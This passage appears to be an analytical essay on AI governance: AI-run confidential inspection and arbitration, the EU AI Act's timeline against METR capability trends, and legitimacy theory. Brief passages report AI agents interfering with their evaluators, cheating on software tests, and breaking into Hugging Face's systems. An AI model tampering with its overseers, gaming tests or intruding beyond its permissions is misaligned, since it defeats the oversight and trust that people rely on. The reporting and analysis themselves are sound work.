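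The arbitrator could also control an escrow account holding deposits that the parties would lose if they broke the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, cheating brings an extra 1, so a deposit worth 2 would deter it if the chance of losing the deposit was above one-half. Companies with revenue of tens of billions of dollars would have to deposit huge sums, and it is hard to imagine a deposit that would deter a government that thought it was about to gain a lasting military advantage.

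### Inspecting without giving away secrets

Frontier developers have good reason to keep inspectors out. Their training methods are valuable, and an inspector who has seen them can't forget them. A government would worry even more about letting a foreign inspector near its military systems.

Forethought's confidential inspection tool is meant to let companies check each other's promises without exposing trade secrets. Suppose one company promises not to start any training run above a certain size for six months, and another wants proof. Together they hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all of the first company's data, including records of how its chips were used, and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then sends both companies a report with its answers and how confident it is that it had full access and that nobody tried to mislead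 it. Afterward, the data is deleted from the auditor's servers, whereas a human inspector would remember what she had seen. The second company learns whether the promise was kept but nothing about how the first one trains its models.

A related design would let a public oversight body monitor an institution that might not want to be monitored. The institution would regularly deposit its records in a secure store that no human could read in full. AI systems would compare the records with its public statements and flag contradictions. Forethought has in mind cases such as the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people in a scandal over a faulty computer system. A regulator could use the same method to check a frontier developer's claims about its safety testing.

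The designs are at different stages, by Forethought's own assessment:

| Tool | What is possible now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated negotiation | Helping people prepare, and trials with low stakes | Strong security, and delegates that reliably serve their owner's real interests |
| AI arbitration | Basic versions of most steps | Good judgement in serious cases, provable neutrality, and a way to weigh conflicting evidence about the physical world |
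| Oversight of an institution's records | Comparing documents with decent reliability | Few enough false alarms, defences against false records, and often a new law |
| Confidential inspection | Early work, perhaps on legal or financial audits | Very high reliability, and proof that the auditor can't leak or keep what it sees |

None of these sketches includes a trial that measured an improvement in people's decisions. The suggested starting points are modest, such as letting AI delegates negotiate the temperature of an office.

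Reliability matters because a false accusation could destroy the agreement. Suppose six developers are each inspected monthly, and the auditor wrongly reports a breach in one of every 20 inspections of an honest company. Even if all six keep their promises, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year's 72 inspections is about 97.5 per cent. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 700. The parties would be wise to let humans examine any accusation before anyone starts racing again, although this would also give a real cheater more time.

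Missed breaches are just as worrying, because an auditor can only read what it receives. A company that was cheating could supply forged records or leave out a whole data centre. Iraq deceived nuclear inspectors in much the same way. Forethought suggests starting with systems that try to detect whether they are in a real environment or a counterfeit one. More ambitiously, it imagines robot inspectors that visit offices and interview employees. Rival governments would probably need something like this, since software confined to one site can't search for hidden ones.

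The parties also need to trust the auditor. Forethought proposes research into proving exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with both parties. That would help them confirm which model is running, but they might still not know how it will behave. OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, so an AI auditor examining a very capable model might have to withstand similar attempts. Frontier developers are also the companies best able to build a good auditor, so one of them might end up supplying the auditor that inspects its rivals.

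For now, the human evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit look more practical. Amodei expects them to check whether a company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". With that access, they could also test how often AI auditing tools are wrong, which would be useful evidence for anyone hoping to use the tools between countries later.

### Cartels and coup plotters

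Forethought acknowledges that its tools could also help crime rings, people plotting a coup, and companies that fix prices, which also need to find a deal and check that nobody is cheating on it. AI companies might use the tools to collude against the rest of society. Small groups with clear interests already organise more easily than the public, and better technology could widen that advantage if they got it first.

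The objection is more serious than the general point that technology can be misused, because coup plotters also face a stag hunt. An officer who joins a coup may end up in the government if everyone else joins too, but will probably be shot if no one else does. Would-be plotters often stay loyal because they can't be sure of each other. A tool that let AI developers build trust by testing each other's commitment in confidence would let plotters do the same, which would remove some of this protection against coups.

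Forethought replies that people will almost certainly build these tools anyway, so it is better if those who worry about misuse get involved early. It also argues that the benefits are very large and that society could use the tools to coordinate against plotters. It considers some versions fairly safe, such as open facilitation of group discussions. But rivals in an AI race most need confidential inspection, and the secrecy of that tool makes it useful to criminals. Forethought calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question and asks for more analysis.

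One partial safeguard would be to keep the data secret but make the agreement public. An inspection service could refuse any job unless the parties had registered the terms with a regulator. Developers who wanted to slow down could easily accept this, since they would want their agreement to be known and would probably need the government's permission under competition law anyway. Plotters and price-fixers could not accept it, though they could still run a private copy of similar software that didn't require registration. They would then have to trust whichever of them had set it up.

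## The EU AI Act and the objection that institutions are too slow

A plan for slowing AI down, or a tool for verifying a slowdown, helps only if it is in place before the decisive choices are made. Many sceptics expect institutions to act too late, however good the ideas are. The European Union's AI Act is one test of this claim, because it was the first broad AI law from a major power and the date of each stage is public.

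### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

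OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made the draft Act look out of date. Six days later, the member states' governments agreed on their position but deferred most of the details about general-purpose AI. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, voting to impose duties on the developers of the underlying models regardless of how their customers used them. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect their own promising AI companies, and negotiators did not settle the matter until December.

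Under the final text, developers must document their general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | Governments agree on their position | 19 |
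| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 25 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses apply | 79 |
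| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 87 |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that developers of new general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before the Commission's AI Office could enforce them. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, require a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue.

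The last two dates in the table were originally earlier. Companies were due to meet the duties for listed high-risk uses by 2 August 2026, but the technical standards they needed to show compliance weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists December 2027 as the new deadline for those uses, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows another group of duties moving from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*, six days before the original 2 August deadline.

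The EU took 39 months to pass the Act and about eight months to postpone part of it. A postponement is simpler to write, and companies wanted this one, but the approaching deadline probably also sped it up.

It is too early to measure whether the Act has made any model safer, but its speed is easier to judge. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models 63 months after proposing the Act. That was 44 months after the release of ChatGPT, when most politicians noticed the problem.

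### How far AI moved in the meantime

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how quickly they improve. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model. Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one-half, so METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's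 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

In January 2026 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every 196 days since its data series began in 2019. At that rate, task length would double nearly ten times over the Act's 63 months, an increase of about a thousandfold. At METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling, it would double nine times, an increase of about 500-fold.

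Recent growth has been faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests and published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from 30 seconds to 40 hours is a 4,800-fold increase, or about 12 doublings in four years.

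These figures are rough. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 hours to 66. Counting doublings also exaggerates some of the earlier progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

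The tasks are also unusually tidy. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear speed-up since 2024 on several measures, but cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work whose results are hard to check. METR's November tests support that caution. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

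Data from inside the companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, which is far from handling a week's work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening.

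Naam is right about the level, but the trend is less comforting. In March OpenAI's agents had completed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so by October they did better on tasks twice as long than they had on the shorter ones seven months before. That is at least one doubling in seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. (Naam's comparison uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, and by that standard growth from June to October fell far below the projections.)

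### The objection as an inequality

Let R be an institution's response time, and let T be the time left, meaning the months between people recognising a problem and the moment when a decision can no longer do much about it. The institution acts in time only if

R < T

If legislators started a new law in November 2026 and again needed 63 months, they could enforce it from about February 2032. Whether that is soon enough depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasts differ widely.

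Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects the most alarming forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very many people or the government is overthrown. The article adds that even among people who worry about such outcomes, the more common view is that they are a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below one-half, but would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028.

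AI researchers as a whole have predicted much later dates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median estimate for human-level AI was 2047, according to Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*. But the survey predates most of the progress described above. A law that became enforceable in 2032 would be three years late by thezvi's estimate and 15 years early by the survey's median.

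Much of the recent alarm followed a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. thezvi thinks forecasters should have shortened their estimates months earlier, and that some are now overreacting.

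At the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, 63 months would contain about 52 years of technological progress, roughly the time from the first transistor to the dot-com boom.

### What AI could shorten

AI could plausibly speed up much of the paperwork in lawmaking. It could summarise consultation responses, compare drafts, translate them into the EU's 24 official languages, and write first versions of technical standards. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that such work makes up 30 per cent of the 63 months and that AI does it ten times faster:

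63 × (0.70 + 0.30 / 10) ≈ 46 months

Even if AI did that part instantly, the law would still take 44 months because of bargaining between governments, elections, ratification and the time companies get to prepare. Nobody has measured how the time was actually divided for the AI Act.

With that saving, a law begun in November 2026 would be enforceable in September 2030 instead of February 2032. The difference matters only if the decisive choices fall in those 17 months, since either date would be too late for choices made in 2028 and early enough for choices made in 2040.

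The same arithmetic may apply to AI companies. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, but the company's progress had only about doubled. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress. Still, speeding up one part of a job 12-fold rarely speeds up the whole job by that much.

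Legislators could save almost as much time without any AI. Of the Act's 63 months, 24 passed between its entry into force and the start of enforcement, because the legislators chose those dates. Halving the wait would have saved a year, but it would also have given companies and the AI Office less time to prepare. The missing standards show that this is a real drawback.

Moving faster would have had another drawback. If AI had shortened every stage of the Act by the same 27 per cent, negotiators would have reached their deal around March 2023, three months before Parliament voted for duties on the underlying models. They might well have passed a law that barely covered the most important AI systems, which the Act covers properly in part because it was late. A faster legislature therefore also needs a quick way to correct what it missed.

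### Emergencies, and powers agreed in advance

Governments act much faster in an emergency than when they write a broad law from scratch. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection regulator ordered it to stop using Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service there almost immediately and restored it about a month later. In June 2026, the American government was blocking Mythos 5, which Anthropic had only recently released, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

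In both cases officials stopped something, which is quicker than deciding what should replace it. Rost also notes that emergency powers tend to spread and persist when leaders face less pressure to give them up. Rost recalls the Roman general Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in 16 days and resigned at once. Cincinnatus had a six-month limit, and his community expected him to leave.

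The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provides a second timeline. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training.

The official response took longer. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in the second week of September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. On 29 September, 75 days after the disclosure, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed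 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). As of November, outside evaluators still needed AI companies' permission to get access, Mother Jones reported.

Officials acted within 8 to 11 weeks, far quicker than 63 months, but none of these steps forced a developer to do anything. Officials would have had stronger options if legislators had agreed on the powers beforehand. The ozone treaty's adjustment clause set out such powers in advance, and the AI Act now does so to some extent. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the governments object within a few months. It can also order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, so the next European response might take weeks.

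That makes the 63 months look partly like an investment. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and Anthropic has not released the models that have been speeding up its research.

### Fewer decision-makers, or more time

EU laws need a majority in Parliament and the support of most of the 27 governments. Decisions about frontier AI could involve far fewer people, since there are so few frontier developers. Those developers' leaders can make promises within hours, as the pacing pledges of September 2026 showed. Relying on such promises is faster than passing laws, but somewhat less permanent, because the leaders can break them just as quickly. It is also less legitimate, because the billions of people affected would have had no say.

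The other way to satisfy the inequality is to raise T by slowing AI down. Another invented example shows how the remedies add up. At the pace Faisal reports, models would go from work-week tasks to work-year tasks in about 20 months. Suppose that is all the time left, and that a slowdown adds two years:

| Measures taken | Response time (months) | Time left (months) | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
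| None | 63 | 20 | No |
| AI does the paperwork | 46 | 20 | No |
| Slowdown only | 63 | 44 | No |
| Slowdown, and AI does the paperwork | 46 | 44 | No, narrowly |
| The same, with half the wait before enforcement | 34 | 44 | Yes |

The three measures together are enough, though no single one is. AI-assisted lawmaking saves only 17 months, but that may be a poor reason to reject it, because those months matter more in combination with the other two measures. The slowdown is the least certain of the three, because President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both oppose the idea, according to The Indian Express.

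There may also be more time than the alarmed forecasters think. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By then, it argued, companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Faisal's figures don't show this slowdown yet. But the models' weakness at tasks that need judgement could delay the most dangerous abilities, even if the length of tasks they can complete keeps doubling.

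thezvi's advice is to have a plan that works either way. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad one, he argues, and so is a plan that has no fallback if the crucial events come later. For reformers, this means pursuing emergency powers now while continuing with slower reforms that would pay off only in the 2030s. It gives them little reason to choose between the two, except that both need the attention of the same few officials.

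### Institutions that weaken while reformers improve them

The inequality assumes that an institution does not get worse while people work on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken institutions during that time without any coup or rebellion by machines.

They reason that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has a motive to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI takes over most of this work, the motive fades, and people can no longer apply pressure by refusing to work. Elections could continue, but people would have less power to enforce the results. People's losses of influence over governments and companies might also reinforce each other, since companies that need few workers could use their profits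 to lobby for rules that favour still more automation.

Some oil-rich states give a rough idea of the danger, because rulers who live on royalties have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway shows that the outcome isn't inevitable, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but offer little measurement of it. Nobody has yet shown that a government became less responsive because AI replaced its staff, and such a change would be hard to detect until it was well advanced.

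In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the American law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey warn of a more immediate threat. They say courts, universities and the press depend on people who know their subject, argue with one another and answer for their decisions. In their view, AI as companies now design it erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from each other, so ordinary use is enough to damage these institutions.

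This argument applies to the paperwork that AI is supposed to speed up. An official who spends three months reading comments on a draft law learns which objections are serious and who is frightened. If she reads a summary instead, she saves the three months but learns less, and after some years nobody in her office may be able to recognise a bad summary.

Hartzog and Silbey go too far if they mean that every use of AI has these effects. The AI facilitator in the hiring experiment, for example, got people to share more information with each other. A ministry could also protect its staff's skills by having them do a random sample of the work by hand and comparing their results with the AI's. This would take back some of the time the AI saved, but it would also show how often the AI was wrong.

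### Governing systems far more capable than the governors

Better design may not solve every problem, even with plenty of time. Rost sorts the failures of his imagined superintelligent authority into those that designers could fix and those that need new political theory.

He puts two problems in the first group, both hard but of a familiar kind. A single authority could fail all at once, so designers might use several systems that check each other. The authority's powers would also tend to grow, because each success would tempt legislators to give it another task. Courts could enforce the limits of its mandate.

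The other two concern legitimacy and domination. According to the American philosopher John Rawls, power is legitimate only if citizens could accept the reasons for it, so they must be able to understand those reasons. Researchers may learn to read an AI system's reasoning if it is merely hidden, but no transparency rule would help if no human could follow the reasoning even when it was laid out in full.

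The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as living under someone who could interfere with you at will, even if they never do. The usual remedy is to give people a way to challenge and overrule those in power, but this is much less effective against a system that can outthink everyone who might challenge it.

Ordinary safeguards would also tend to fail together if the system being overseen were vastly more capable than its overseers, because, Rost argues, every safeguard depends on their ability to judge its work. By contrast, if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him.

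One could object that Rost's premises already contain his conclusion. He takes his conditions from theories written for human governments, then applies them to an authority defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for real institutions, so they don't guarantee failure. That authority is also an extreme case, since most people who want AI to improve institutions would leave humans in charge. But he expects milder versions of the problem well before superintelligence, as officials come to rely on advice they can't evaluate.

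Rost sees some promise in an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. On this view, people could trust a system because of its record without understanding how it works, as long as they can still judge that record themselves. This favours using AI where results are easy to check, as with short-range forecasts, and not for decisions whose success only the AI could assess.

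A better theory of legitimacy might take decades to develop, and AI may not speed this up much yet. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments for its November update.
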